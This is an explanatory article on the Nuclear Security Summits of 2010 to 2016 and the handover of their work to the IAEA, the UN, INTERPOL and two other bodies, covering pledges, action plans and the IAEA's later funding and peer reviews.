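# The planned ending of the Nuclear Security Summits in 2016 and the handover to standing institutions

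## What the Nuclear Security Summits were and what they set out to secure

The Nuclear Security Summits were four meetings of national leaders, held between April 2010 and April 2016, on keeping the ingredients of nuclear weapons away from terrorists and thieves. Fifty-three states took part. US President Barack Obama proposed the first summit in a speech in Prague on 5 April 2009. He called nuclear terrorism the most immediate and extreme threat to global security and announced an effort to secure all vulnerable nuclear material within four years. The leaders made voluntary promises and met every two years to account for them, but did not write a treaty or found an organisation. In 2016 they ended the series and left the remaining work to five existing bodies.

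### Nuclear security and its materials

*Nuclear Security Briefing Book* (Barrow, Bowen and colleagues, 2022) follows the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked nuclear organisation in Vienna, in defining nuclear security as preventing, detecting and responding to theft, sabotage, unauthorised access, illegal transfer and other malicious acts involving nuclear material, other radioactive substances or the facilities that hold them. Security measures such as fences, guards and staff background checks protect against thieves, saboteurs and disloyal employees. Nuclear safety, by contrast, deals with accidents, such as the one at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in 2011. Safeguards are the IAEA's checks that a government is not diverting civil material into weapons.

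IAEA inspectors verify safeguards, but no international inspector has the right to check whether a state guards its nuclear material well. Laura Holgate, the American official who led the summit preparations, explains in an essay for *The Nuclear Security Summits* (Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly, 2018) that this is because governments have long regarded protecting the material as a purely sovereign matter.

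The summits gave special attention to the two materials that can fuel a nuclear explosive, highly enriched uranium (HEU) and plutonium. Natural uranium is only 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent. Uranium counts as HEU at 20 percent or more, and weapons typically use about 90 percent. Many research reactors, some of them on university sites, also ran on HEU. Plutonium forms inside reactors and becomes usable in a weapon once a chemical plant has separated it from the spent fuel.

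Producing HEU or plutonium takes an industrial base that only states have had, so a terrorist group would have to steal or buy the material. The remaining obstacles are smaller. Barrow and colleagues cite an estimate that a team of 19 could build a crude uranium device, which fires one piece of HEU into another, in about a year. A plutonium bomb needs a more difficult design that squeezes a sphere of the metal inwards. The IAEA uses 25 kilograms of HEU or 8 kilograms of plutonium as a rough guide to how much a bomb takes. The world held roughly 2,000 tonnes of HEU and plutonium combined, in civilian and military programmes, according to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2016) on the summits.

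Known losses are small by comparison. The IAEA's incident database contains 14 confirmed cases of unauthorised possession of HEU or plutonium between 1993 and 2019, mostly in amounts below a kilogram, though nobody knows how many cases went undetected. The later summits paid more attention to radioactive sources from hospitals and industry. These cannot produce a nuclear explosion, but a "dirty bomb" made with them could contaminate a city district.

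### How the summits worked

| Summit | Dates | States | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | 12–13 April 2010 | 47 | A communiqué, a work plan and the first national pledges |
| Seoul | 26–27 March 2012 | 53 | Joint pledges by groups of states, and national progress reports |
| The Hague | 24–25 March 2014 | 53 | A joint pledge to apply IAEA guidance in national rules |
| Washington | 31 March–1 April 2016 | 52 | Action plans for five existing bodies |

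The missing state in 2016 was Russia, whose withdrawal from the preparations *Improving Nuclear Security* (2021) discusses.

In *The Nuclear Security Summits*, a retrospective written ten years after the last summit, Holgate recalls that her team deliberately kept the guest list small enough for a real discussion. It picked some 50 countries that together held more than 98 percent of the world's weapons-usable material. The group brought together countries with very different positions, including India, Israel and Pakistan, which have never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and countries that have no nuclear weapons. Meeting outside the United Nations system also let the organisers write their own procedure. The selective guest list caused resentment among the states that were not invited.

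Each government appointed a "sherpa", a G7 term for a senior official who can speak for the leader and get ministries at home to carry out commitments. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit in Washington, quotes the American sherpa, Gary Samore, as saying that the sherpas met three times before the first summit. Their deputies, the sous-sherpas, met more often. Holgate, the American deputy, remembers the sherpas spending their meetings mostly on speaking order, delegation sizes and seating. The deputies negotiated the text, gathered pledges and listened to briefings on the threat.

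Every summit produced a communiqué that combined shared aims with caveats, because every leader had to accept the text. The 2010 meeting added a more detailed programme, the White House's *Work Plan of the Washington Nuclear Security Summit*, but it too was a voluntary political commitment. Individual governments made more specific promises, which diplomats called "house gifts". Barrow and colleagues counted 67 of them from 30 states in 2010. Ukraine, Mexico and Kazakhstan promised to get rid of HEU, Norway pledged $3.3 million to the IAEA's security fund, and Canada offered to pay for removing HEU from Mexico and Vietnam. Many of these promises followed weeks of pressure from American embassies and offers of technical help.

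At Seoul, groups of states also began making joint pledges, known as "gift baskets". Cann, Davenport and Parker (2016), in *The Nuclear Security Summit*, count 13 of these in 2012 and 14 in 2014, when more than half were updates. Any participant could start one, on any subject, provided that others signed. A reluctant state could block a sentence in the communiqué, but it could only stay out of a gift basket. The signatories of the most ambitious one, from 2014, promised to write the intent of the IAEA's voluntary security guidance into their own regulations. They then had the IAEA circulate the text to all its members as an information circular, INFCIRC/869, which opened it to states that had never attended a summit. China and India joined in 2016.

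Reporting was the most contested part. Before Seoul, states rejected a common template for progress reports, and some disliked reporting on non-binding pledges at all. Yet Cann and colleagues found that more than 90 percent of participants filed a national report in 2012 and again in 2014. The reports differed widely in length and candour, and no one verified them.

### Why a fixed date with leaders present produced results

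The organisers believed that experts already knew how to protect nuclear material but that governments lacked the will to pay for it. The Arms Control Association's *World Leaders Vow to Boost Nuclear Security* reported that Samore made the same point in 2010, calling physical protection something governments know how to do. The difficult decisions concerned money and institutional habit. Someone had to close a facility, convert a reactor to another fuel or give up uranium that a research institute had owned for decades. A head of government, unlike a delegate in Vienna, can settle disputes between ministries over such decisions.

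The summ的 schedule pushed countries to keep their pledges, which Cann and colleagues describe as politically though not legally binding. A leader or senior official announced each pledge before other leaders and the press, and everyone expected the country to return two years later with progress to report. Officials who had been planning a uranium shipment for years now had a deadline, and completing the shipment gave their leader something to announce at the next summit. The White House spoke of a "high-level forcing effect".

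The timing of HEU removals offers some support. Kutchesfahani and colleagues list 11 countries that became free of HEU between the first summit and the end of April 2016. Ukraine and Mexico did so in March 2012, the month of the Seoul summit, and Argentina in April 2016, the month of the last summit. A comparison with the IAEA also offers some support. Its first ministerial conference on nuclear security, in 2013, drew 125 countries and 34 ministers but ended with a consensus declaration that contained no specific commitments. The Arms Control Association's *Recalibrating the Path to Nuclear Security* attributes this to political dynamics within the agency.

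Neither piece of evidence isolates the effect of leaders' attendance. The IAEA conference also had a far larger membership than the summits and no tradition of pledging. A deadline can bring forward a project that would have been finished anyway, and governments could present a recently completed project as a house gift. Much of the testimony also comes from people who ran the summits. The summits probably sped up work for which plans and money often existed, and in some cases where these were lacking, prompted governments to make the missing decision.

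### Results by 2016, and what the numbers count

The most often quoted figure is 935 national commitments, which Holgate still uses. Kutchesfahani and colleagues counted them by reviewing the actions of all 53 participants from 2010 to 2016, mainly through the states' own progress reports. They found between 8 and 30 per country, with an average of 18. The items vary greatly in importance. Argentina's entry, for example, lists the disposal of its HEU stock and the hosting of a sherpa meeting as separate items. The White House counted far fewer, with over 260 national commitments at the first three summits and nearly 90 more in 2016, excluding that year's gift baskets. The 935 is therefore best read as a count of what governments did and reported under the heading of the summits, and it poorly reflects how far the risk fell.

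Cann and colleagues estimated that governments had fulfilled more than 90 percent of their 2010 pledges by the time of the Seoul summit, and the White House estimated that they had fulfilled over three-quarters of the pledges from the first three summits combined. Both estimates depend largely on what governments chose to disclose.

The removal of material is firmer ground, though here too the counts differ:

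- Cann and colleagues count countries holding any weapons-usable material, HEU or plutonium. The number fell from 32 in 2010 to 24 at the end of 2015.
- They also count 12 countries that newly became free of HEU. That number is larger partly because a country can give up its HEU and still hold plutonium.
- The White House named 14 countries and Taiwan as having cleared their territory.
- Neakrase (2026), in *Sustaining Nuclear Security in an Evolving World*, gives 15 countries that eliminated their civilian stocks.
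- Kutchesfahani and colleagues write of a fall from more than 50 countries to 22. The 50 is a historical high from well before the summits, so most of that decline is not theirs.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* on HEU reduction uses "free of HEU" to mean that a country has no more than one kilogram left.

The removals were small by weight. Cann and colleagues report more than 1,500 kilograms of HEU and plutonium recovered or eliminated, which is less than a tenth of one percent of 2,000 tonnes. The benefit was that fewer places held material a thief could steal. Advocates most often cite Ukraine, which shipped out its last HEU two years before Russia seized Crimea, so there was none to lose in the fighting. In 2018, Holgate listed the security of military stocks among the unfinished business.

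The summits also helped bring into force a 2005 amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material. The convention originally covered civil material in international transport. The amendment extended it to material in domestic use and storage and to nuclear facilities, but needed ratification by two-thirds of the parties. It took effect on 8 May 2016, five weeks after the last summit. The White House counted over 80 new ratifications, and Kutchesfahani and colleagues describe a five-fold increase, but both count from 2009, a year before the first summit. Barrow and colleagues put the number of ratifications at 35 when that summit opened. Entry into force required about 101, so the increase from then was closer to threefold.

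Most of the new parties to the treaty had never attended a summit. Kutchesfahani and colleagues count 30 ratifications by summit participants and 52 by other states between April 2010 and mid-2018. Neakrase credits the summits with speeding up ratification by both groups. That is plausible, since the participants campaigned for the treaty elsewhere, but the IAEA was promoting it too. The summits did less about the weakness of the international rules themselves, and just before the final meeting Cann and colleagues judged that little had been done about it.

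### The five bodies that received the work

From the start, the organisers aimed both to collect pledges and to strengthen the institutions already working on nuclear security. They chose five of these institutions to strengthen.

The IAEA was founded in 1957 and had about 170 member states by the end of the summits. Its statute does not mention nuclear security, so a plan that its board approves every four years serves as its mandate in this area. The agency writes guidance and sends advisers to states that ask, but it cannot compel anyone. According to Kutchesfahani and colleagues, its regular budget provided 5.4 million euros for this work in 2016, and voluntary contributions provided 47.5 million.

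The United Nations, with its near-universal membership, contributes legal force through Security Council Resolution 1540. The resolution, which the Council adopted unanimously in April 2004, obliges every state to keep weapons of mass destruction and related materials from non-state actors. The committee that oversees it cannot verify compliance or enforce it, and relies on reports that governments submit voluntarily and unevenly.

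INTERPOL, the International Criminal Police Organization, dates from 1923 and links the police forces of its member countries, which fund it through annual dues. It had 190 members in 2016. It trains investigators to work at nuclear crime scenes and circulates notices about known smugglers, but national police make the arrests.

The Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism is a voluntary partnership that the United States and Russia launched in 2006 and co-chaired. By 2016 it had 86 partner nations and five official observers, according to the White House's *United States Participation in the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism*. It runs workshops and exercises. It has no treaty, permanent secretariat or membership fees, so it depends on what its partners, above all the two chairs, are willing to organise.

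The Global Partnership Against the Spread of Weapons and Materials of Mass Destruction is a group of donors that the G8 countries founded at their 2002 summit in Kananaskis, Canada. Its members pledged 20 billion dollars over ten years, half of it from the United States, at first mainly for securing weapons and materials in the former Soviet Union. The G8 extended the partnership in 2011, and by 2018 it had more than 25 members. They pay for projects in other countries but have no authority over how those countries protect their material.

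## How the 2016 Washington summit ended the series and wrote the handover

The summits had no charter and no fixed number of meetings. Each took place because a government offered to host it, so the series could end without a vote. For a time it looked likely to stop at The Hague in 2014. In *Beyond Nuclear Summitry* (2014), a study of what the IAEA might take over, Trevor Findlay recalls "feverish concern" in some quarters about what would follow. Obama postponed the question on 19 June 2013, when he announced in Berlin that the United States would host another summit in 2016.

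### The decision at The Hague

The leaders discussed the future of the series on the afternoon of 25 March 2014, the last day of the Hague summit. Obama summed up the discussion in the closing session (White House, *President Obama Speaks at the Nuclear Security Summit*, 2014). He said the consensus, "based on what I heard", was that 2016 should be a "transition summit". Leaders would attend once more, while the work moved to a more sustainable arrangement run by ministers and technical staff.

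He then said that over the next two years governments should complete the steps they had already identified, so that they could "finish strong" in 2016. They should also send Washington ideas for a permanent structure to connect the summits' work with the IAEA, INTERPOL, the United Nations and the existing treaties. The leaders would ratify the result at the last meeting, which Obama then expected to hold in Chicago.

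The ending therefore rested on an American summary of a leaders' conversation, and for a while some people close to the process treated it as provisional. Choubey, a senior NTI official, still wrote of "what may be the last summit" in *From Sprint to Marathon*, an assessment of the Hague summit. By March 2016 the American position was firm. In the statement *The 2016 Nuclear Security Summit*, Jenkins, a US ambassador working on the summit, described the coming meeting as the last in its current format.

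### Why they stopped

Obama's explanation in 2014 was that ministers and experts could sustain the work for longer than leaders could. Others involved were blunter about the leaders' limited patience. Piet de Klerk, the Dutch sherpa, told Davenport and Horner (*Securing the 2014 Summit*, 2013) that "you can give a political impetus only so often" before its effect declines. Findlay reports that the Dutch encountered "summit fatigue" in their consultations and a reluctance to keep making new promises.

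The agenda had also become less suitable for leaders. By 2014 governments had completed most of the easier HEU removals. The remaining work included staff training, reviews by foreign experts and cooperation with industry. Findlay argues that this work needed sustained attention to detail more than dramatic pledges, and that officials had always done most of the summits' work.

Obama's departure from office in January 2017 also mattered. Findlay thought a successor from either party was unlikely to continue the meetings. The project depended heavily on American pressure and help. A final summit in the United States would let Obama close the series himself.

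The guest list was also a weakness. Choubey mentions persistent complaints about exclusion, and Holgate recalls in a retrospective that many diplomats had feared from the start that the summits would compete with the established bodies. *What path for nuclear security beyond the 2016 summit?* is a written debate among three specialists, published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. In it, Hubert Foy, a Cameroonian working in Ghana, argued that moving the work to existing institutions could involve every UN member, including countries never invited to a summit.

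Obama hoped that announcing the end of the summits two years ahead would make governments hurry. But Findlay pointed out that a government facing an expensive decision might instead accept some criticism and wait for the summits to finish.

### What others proposed

The most ambitious alternative was a new treaty, which the Nuclear Security Governance Experts Group proposed in *Responsibility Beyond Rules* (2013). The report grew out of three international workshops and made 30 recommendations. The group thought the first two summits had concentrated on carrying out the existing rules and had neglected the gaps between them. It wanted leaders at the Hague summit to recognise the need for a unifying agreement, which governments would negotiate and bring into force by 2020.

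The group also proposed a simpler step that could start earlier. It had identified roughly 55 treaties, services and voluntary initiatives that a country could join or apply. Each government would fill in a checklist of those it used and could submit it to the IAEA in confidence. A consultation process would then confirm the answers. The checklist would have given officials a common way to measure progress, which the summits' uneven national reports did not provide.

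The White House considered binding standards out of reach. *Summit Looks Ahead Amid Concerns* (Reif and Horner, 2016) quotes a senior official who argued in a February 2016 email that the 2005 amendment to the physical protection convention had taken more than ten years to gather enough ratifications, and that only a fraction of IAEA members had endorsed INFCIRC/869, the 2014 pledge to apply the agency's guidance. This is good evidence that a treaty open to all IAEA members would have struggled, but weaker evidence about what a smaller group could have accepted, since 35 of the 53 summit states had signed the 2014 pledge at the outset.

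Findlay suggested ways for the IAEA to adopt the summits' methods. It could set aside half a day of each ministerial conference for national pledges, much as UN agencies hold pledging conferences after disasters. Its director general could use the sherpas as an advisory group, and its staff could keep a public register of what states had promised and done. The agency already kept a similar online record for its post-Fukushima safety plan.

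Neither the IAEA nor the summit participants had prepared for a handover. Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's director general, said in April 2013 that it was up to the participants to assign the agency any new functions. Findlay found that the participants did not know how they would do this. The summits had a way of working to hand over, but no staff, budget or organisation.

On request, the IAEA sends teams of foreign experts to review a country's physical protection, and more than half of the summit states had accepted such a mission by late 2013. De Klerk wondered whether summits could eventually become unnecessary if every country routinely accepted these reviews, because governments might no longer need pressure from leaders. He also thought the work might require new institutions, because the IAEA deals only with civilian material.

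Other proposals kept the leaders involved. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation urged Obama to arrange a 2018 summit before he left office, arguing that continuing was easier than building a new process. The European Leadership Network's *2016 Nuclear Security Summit* suggested that leaders meet less often, with lower-level meetings in between. In the Bulletin debate, Michael Fuchs, the American participant, wanted to keep holding summits every two years. After the 2016 summit ended without a commitment to do so, he proposed either short meetings of leaders during the UN General Assembly or a meeting of foreign and energy ministers every two years. He admitted that the leaders' meetings could get lost among the other events in New York.

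Several people warned against ending the summits. William Perry, a former US defence secretary, said in the Atlantic Council's *What Next After Obama's Final Nuclear Security Summit?* that he feared progress would stop after the meeting. Pomper (2016), in *The Nuclear Security Summit Will Leave Unfinished Work*, thought the demand for quick, visible results had exhausted the participants well before they had secured all high-risk material. In a separate commentary that Reif and Horner quote, he predicted that the subject would drop from high politics to a technical concern. Nilsu Goren, the Turkish participant in the Bulletin debate, disagreed. She had worried before the summit about losing momentum, but afterwards argued that more summits would only create fatigue and that the IAEA's conferences were the right place to follow up.

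### The communiqué of 1 April 2016

The leaders confirmed near the close of the communiqué of the Nuclear Security Summit (2016) that the meeting marked the end of the process "in this format". The phrase allowed later leaders to revive the summits in another form, but the text contains no date, procedure or condition for doing so. According to the White House transcript, Dutch Prime Minister Mark Rutte assured colleagues that morning that everyone present would be ready to meet again if a need arose. The leaders also affirmed that the three earlier communiqués and the 2010 work plan would continue to guide them, though there would be no future summit at which to review those commitments.

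The leaders resolved to implement the five attached action plans "on a voluntary basis" and consistently with national laws. The plans applied to the organisations "to which we respectively belong", so a summit state outside the Global Partnership, for instance, took on nothing under that group's plan. Promises at the earlier summits had also been voluntary, but leaders had made them with another summit due two years later.

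The leaders relied on the IAEA to sustain political attention. They welcomed its "regular high-level international conferences", beginning with one in December 2016, as a way to maintain momentum, but did not set how often they should take place. Reif and Horner, like Goren, expected a conference every three years, but after 2016 the interval became four. The leaders also did not promise to attend. Their governments agreed in the IAEA action plan to take part "at a high level", which could mean sending a minister or a senior official.

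In the communiqué, the leaders also said they wanted to keep the network of officials and experts who had prepared the summits, and to bring in other states. A smaller number of governments created a body for this, the Nuclear Security Contact Group, in a separate joint statement rather than in the communiqué.

Military material received less attention than some had expected. Choubey had predicted that it would be a central issue in 2016 because it made up about 85 percent of the world's weapons-usable stocks. The leaders reaffirmed that each state is responsible for securing all its material, including material in weapons, but none of the five action plans mentions military stocks.

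### How the action plans worked

In an interview with Suzuki in *Nuclear Security Policy of the Obama Administration*, Holgate said that strengthening the existing institutions was as important as winning national pledges, and summarised the aim for those institutions in four verbs: elevate, empower, enhance and energise. The Americans dealt with all five institutions because some summit participants did not belong to all of them. South Korea added INTERPOL at the second summit because stopping smugglers is police work.

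The states at the 2016 summit wrote plans for these bodies but could not instruct them, because the bodies answered to all their members. Fifty-two states attended, less than a third of the IAEA's 168 members and an even smaller share of INTERPOL's 190, though they included many of the richest and most influential members. Most of them sat permanently or frequently on the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors.

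The drafters solved this with two kinds of promise. Participating states promised to do some things themselves, such as inviting a review mission or contributing money. Where the organisation had to decide, they promised to "advocate" the action as members, through its normal decision-making bodies. All five plans contain nearly the same introductory paragraph explaining this. It limits the states' own promises to what their laws, policies, capacities and available resources allow, and limits assistance to countries that request it.

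The Nuclear Security Summit's *Action Plan in Support of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2016) illustrates the method. It has 40 numbered items under 13 headings, from high-level support to computer security. In 26 of them, the states promise only to advocate something. In one more, they promise both to advocate something and to use the IAEA's services and lend it experts. The other 13 cover what states would do themselves, sometimes with the agency, such as contributing to its Nuclear Security Fund, hosting review missions periodically and following its code of conduct on radioactive sources.

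In one of the more specific items, the summit states promised to advocate that the IAEA develop a proposed method for countries to report cyber attacks on nuclear sites. Their diplomats in Vienna would raise the idea and seek other members' support. If the agency's governing bodies agreed, its staff would draft a method, and each country would then decide whether to use it. A summit state could fully keep its promise by speaking in favour of the idea at a meeting, even if no country ever filed a report.

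The plans differed greatly in their balance of direct action and advocacy. In the *Action Plan in Support of the International Criminal Police Organization* (2016), 16 of the 22 items are advocacy, because most of the items concern work by INTERPOL's own staff, such as training police and documenting successful investigations. The *Action Plan in Support of the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism* (2016) has only one advocacy item among 33. The initiative had no permanent secretariat to lobby, so the partners promised to host the exercises and workshops themselves.

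The *Action Plan in Support of the Global Partnership* (2016) falls in between. The partnership's members promised to fund and coordinate projects in 11 areas, and to advocate most of the changes to how the partnership worked. The *Action Plan in Support of the United Nations* (2016) has only two advocacy items out of 19, even though the UN has a large secretariat. Most of the others concern duties that governments already had under Resolution 1540 and the International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism, a treaty on prosecuting such crimes.

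| Plan for | Numbered items | Items opening with a promise to advocate | Dates or intervals | Money |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| IAEA | 40 | 26 | None | "Reliable and sufficient resources", without a sum |
| INTERPOL | 22 | 16 | None | Extra funds and staff from states able to help |
| Global Partnership | 23 | 10 | Focus areas reviewed every two to three years; at least one matchmaking event a year | Project assistance, without a sum |
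| United Nations | 19 | 2 | Resolution 1540 by 2021; a treaty meeting in 2017 | Trust fund contributions from states able to help |
| Global Initiative | 33 | 1 | None | None |

The verb count shows how much of each plan depended on decisions that the summit states did not control. For the IAEA, which was supposed to have the central role, that was about two-thirds of the items. The count does not measure how demanding a plan was. The Global Initiative's members promised almost entirely their own actions, but did not specify how many exercises they would hold, or where. A promise to advocate a specific reporting method for cyber incidents could achieve more than a promise to "build awareness".

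Each of the five plans includes an item on coordinating with the other bodies, mainly at information exchange meetings hosted by the IAEA. These meetings already existed, and they gave the IAEA no authority over the other four bodies.

Russia objected to how the participants had prepared the plans. Reif and Horner report that on 7 April 2016 President Vladimir Putin said a main reason for his absence was that the organisers had invited Russia to help draft only one of the five. He did not think a major nuclear power could attend without influence over the final documents. Russia had already ended most of its nuclear security cooperation with the United States in late 2014, so the drafting dispute was probably not the only reason he stayed away. The dispute still left the plans without the support of a country that co-chaired the Global Initiative and held a permanent seat on the UN Security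 Council.

### Dates, responsible officials, money and reports

Nearly all the firm dates are in the UN plan. The states promised to step up efforts to implement the nuclear security parts of Resolution 1540 in full by 2021. That date came from a 2014 Security Council statement and coincided with the end of a ten-year extension the Council had approved in 2011. States that belonged to the nuclear terrorism convention would also seek a high-level meeting in 2017, ten years after it took effect. The Global Partnership's plan set intervals instead. The group would review its focus areas every two to three years, and members would advocate at least one event a year to match countries needing help with donors. The IAEA plan describes timing with words such as "regular", "periodically" and "as a matter of urgency".

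The plans name some offices but make no individual government responsible for a task. INTERPOL's plan identifies its Radiological and Nuclear Terrorism Prevention Unit as the focal point for this work, and the Global Initiative's plan gives its Implementation and Assessment Group a role in coordinating exercises. All participating states share the other duties. Gift baskets each had one country as chief organiser, though De Klerk observed that even some of those lost momentum after the summit. Naming a lead country for each task would therefore not have guaranteed results, but other governments would at least have known whom to ask.

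No plan specifies an amount of funding. Supporters of the IAEA promised resources and voluntary contributions. The UN and INTERPOL plans limit their requests for extra funds to states "in a position to do so". Members of the Global Partnership promised assistance for projects and agreed to advocate more consistent accounting of their spending.

Reporting changed most when the summits ended. Until 2016, governments had prepared progress reports for the next leaders' meeting. The action plans provide for several kinds of information, including voluntary reports on Resolution 1540, the Global Partnership's annual report and fuller publication of the IAEA's review findings, but they do not require any state to report what it did under the plan itself. Foy notes in the Bulletin debate that seventeen countries adopted a common national reporting form in a separate joint statement. The Contact Group's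 founding statement, published by the White House (2016), lists assessing how states carried out their commitments among the group's tasks.

### Findlay's critique and Holgate's defence

A week after the summit, Findlay assessed the IAEA plan in the Belfer Center's *The Nuclear Security Summit and the IAEA: Advocating Much and Avoiding Specifics*. He called it "more wish list than action plan". The agency had received no new powers and no specific new funding. Its guidance would remain voluntary, with no suggestion that it might develop into standards like those for nuclear safety. He argued that the plan's language was too vague for anyone to hold governments even to the political promises it implied.

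He recognised why the drafters had been cautious. The summit states had no right to instruct the IAEA, and influential IAEA members such as Iran and Russia had not taken part. He still considered it an advance that more than 50 governments had supported a central role for the IAEA in nuclear security, since several countries had strongly opposed giving it any role in the early 2000s. He was also encouraged by the promise to share more of the findings from review missions and by the attention to cyber attacks.

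Matthew Bunn of Harvard went further in an article that Reif and Horner quote, arguing that any of the five plans contained few steps beyond what the institutions were already doing, and too little to fill the gap the summits would leave.

Holgate sees the plans as part of an "upgrade of the multilateral institutions", which she describes in her retrospective as a principal legacy of the summits. As evidence she cites the higher status of the IAEA's nuclear security office, its increased funding, the growing number of treaty members and INTERPOL's greater prominence in the field. She argues that a small group could act quickly where a large organisation might have stalled, then bring its political energy and voluntary contributions into that organisation. Working through established bodies also gave American policy more legitimacy, in her view.

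Most of that evidence dates from before April 2016. The IAEA raised its nuclear security office to a division in 2013, for example, while leaders were still meeting every two years. Holgate therefore has a good case that the summits strengthened the institutions, but that does not answer Findlay's objection that the final plans required little that anyone could check. Some states might have refused to sign firmer commitments. De Klerk found in 2013 that many governments insisted on the phrase "technically and economically feasible" in any text about giving up HEU. Even so, the willing states could have committed to dates and sums in a gift basket, which did not need everyone's consent.

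The plans also depended on diplomats continuing to argue for them after the summit. Holgate concedes in the same retrospective that hopes that they would do so "have not borne out" in forums such as the IAEA. Roth and Bunn reviewed all five plans in a paper for the agency's 2020 conference and found little indication that the plans had driven significant progress.

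## The International Atomic Energy Agency after 2016

The IAEA was to play the central role after the summits ended. Roth and Bunn's *Assessing Progress on Nuclear Security Action Plans* identifies the parts of the action plan for the agency that would have required a change. The summit states wanted the agency to give nuclear security more weight, ministers to meet about it regularly and donors to provide reliable funding. They also promised to invite periodic reviews of their own security and to share more of the results.

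### Nuclear security's weight inside the agency

By 2020 Roth and Bunn saw little sign that nuclear security had become more important at the IAEA. Its staff had organised at least a workshop in each of the plan's 13 areas. But the agency no longer took part in meetings of presidents and prime ministers, and Roth and Bunn suggested that nuclear security might have lost standing within the agency as a result.

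The training programme has expanded since then. The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Review 2025* (2025) describes a new centre at Seibersdorf in Austria, which opened in October 2023 and offers practical courses that few countries can provide themselves. The agency ran 157 courses, workshops and schools in 2024, about a quarter more than in 2023. Between 2022 and 2024 it trained people from 186 countries, more than three times the number of states that ever attended a summit. In a survey six months after courses on detecting smuggled material, 67 percent of respondents said they had used what they learned to make significant improvements at work. This is encouraging, although the trainees were assessing their own progress and may be biased.

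The agency also helps governments draw up national nuclear security plans, which list a country's needs so that donors can see what to pay for. By the end of 2024, 93 countries had approved one, 9.4 percent more than in 2019. Another 17 plans were awaiting government approval.

The summit states had wanted a better balance between the agency's work on security and its work on safety, meaning the prevention of accidents. A rough comparison suggests that safety still receives much more attention. In 2024 the agency carried out ten missions under three security review and advisory services, one of which also covers radiation safety. The Group of 77 (G77) is a coalition of developing countries that speaks jointly with China at the IAEA. Its *Statement of the G-77 and China* (2026) reports 50 missions in 2025 for nuclear safety as a whole. Safety covers more subjects, from power reactors to radioactive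 waste, so equal numbers would not be expected.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made nuclear security more prominent at the IAEA, but mostly because a state's army was occupying the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, a danger that the summits had not addressed. The agency was also sending support missions to Ukraine. The EU (2026) told the agency's board in March 2026 that it was still waiting for a paper on nuclear security guidance in armed conflict.

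### Dependence on donors

Roth and Bunn put the nuclear security division's spending at €38 million in 2015–16 and again in 2016–17. It then fell to €28 million in 2017–18 and €24 million in 2018–19, more than a third below its level at the end of the summits.

Most of the division's money comes from the Nuclear Security Fund, to which governments and other donors contribute voluntarily. The agency allots the contributions to particular projects and may spend them in a later year.

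| Year | Allotted to projects (€ million) | Spent from the fund (€ million) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2020 | 94 | about 15 |
| 2021 | 23 | about 25 |
| 2022 | 20 | about 27 |
| 2023 | 48 | about 32 |
| 2024 | 28 | 33 |

The IAEA published its spending for 2020 to 2023 only as a percentage of the allotment, so those figures are approximate. Spending was low in 2020 because the agency held few in-person meetings during the pandemic. The allotment was larger in 2023 partly because donors were interested in the new training centre.

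Spending in 2024 was well above the level of 2018–19. It is harder to compare with spending in the summit years, because Roth and Bunn give figures for the whole division and the later figures cover only the fund. If the agency's regular budget still added about €5 million, as it did in 2016, the division's spending had roughly returned to the €38 million of 2015–16, although several years of inflation had reduced what that sum could buy.

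The summit states had promised funding that was reliable as well as sufficient, and the record on reliability is worse. Allotments fell by three-quarters between 2020 and 2021. Only 25 of the more than 180 member states contributed between 2020 and 2024. The donors in 2024 were the European Union, 16 non-governmental organisations and 21 governments, including those of China and Pakistan. Until recently, most non-governmental contributions came from organisations that used exhibition space at the agency's conferences.

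Donors also decide how the agency may use most of their money. In 2024 only 9 percent of contributions, or €3.9 million, came without ties to a specific activity. In a typical arrangement, listed in the Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* register, Canada expects its contribution to produce results on the security of small modular reactors, on the transport of radioactive material and on cyber threats to nuclear facilities. Such terms assure a donor's parliament that the money has a purpose, but they make it hard for the agency to move funds to whatever its members need most.

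The agency ended 2024 with €67 million in the fund's reserve, about two years' spending at that year's rate. Donors' conditions prevented it from using the reserve for a list of unfunded projects that matched its members' priorities. In March 2026 the EU spoke of a "significant funding shortfall" in some parts of the programme and called on other donors to give more. The EU had contributed nearly €67 million since 2003, an average of about €3 million a year.

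The G77 opposes the obvious remedy of paying for more nuclear security work from the regular budget, to which every member must contribute. In its *Statement of the Group of 77 and China* (2025), the group recalled that the board created the fund in March 2002 to carry out the agency's first nuclear security plan, and argued that voluntary contributions should remain the fund's only source of money. The group wants to protect the balance between activities such as security and the agency's promotional work, which helps countries use nuclear technology in medicine, farming and energy. A larger security budget could compete with that work for the same dues.

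Events in 2026 also weakened the case for funding nuclear security from the regular budget. Rafael Grossi, the director general, told the board in June that the agency would soon be unable to meet its legal obligations unless it received significant payments. According to nuclear-news' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026), the United States and China together owe 45 percent of the annual budget, and both have increasingly paid late. Compulsory dues would spread the cost of nuclear security among all members, but they would also make the programme depend more on whether those two governments pay on time.

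### Peer reviews

The agency's main service for reviews by foreign experts is the International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS), which began in 1996. The experts compare the host country's laws and regulations with the treaties and the IAEA's guidance. The host can also ask them to look at individual sites or how it transports nuclear material. In July 2024, for example, a team visited the Mihama nuclear power plant in Japan.

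Roth and Bunn counted 15 missions from 2017 to early 2020, over a third of them to countries with weapons-usable material. China, France and Japan were among the hosts. The pandemic then interrupted the programme. Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Efforts to Maintain and Improve the Highest Level of Nuclear Security* records no missions in 2020 and six in 2021. The agency carried out six in 2024, and its *Nuclear Security Report 2025* lists five for the twelve months to June 2025.

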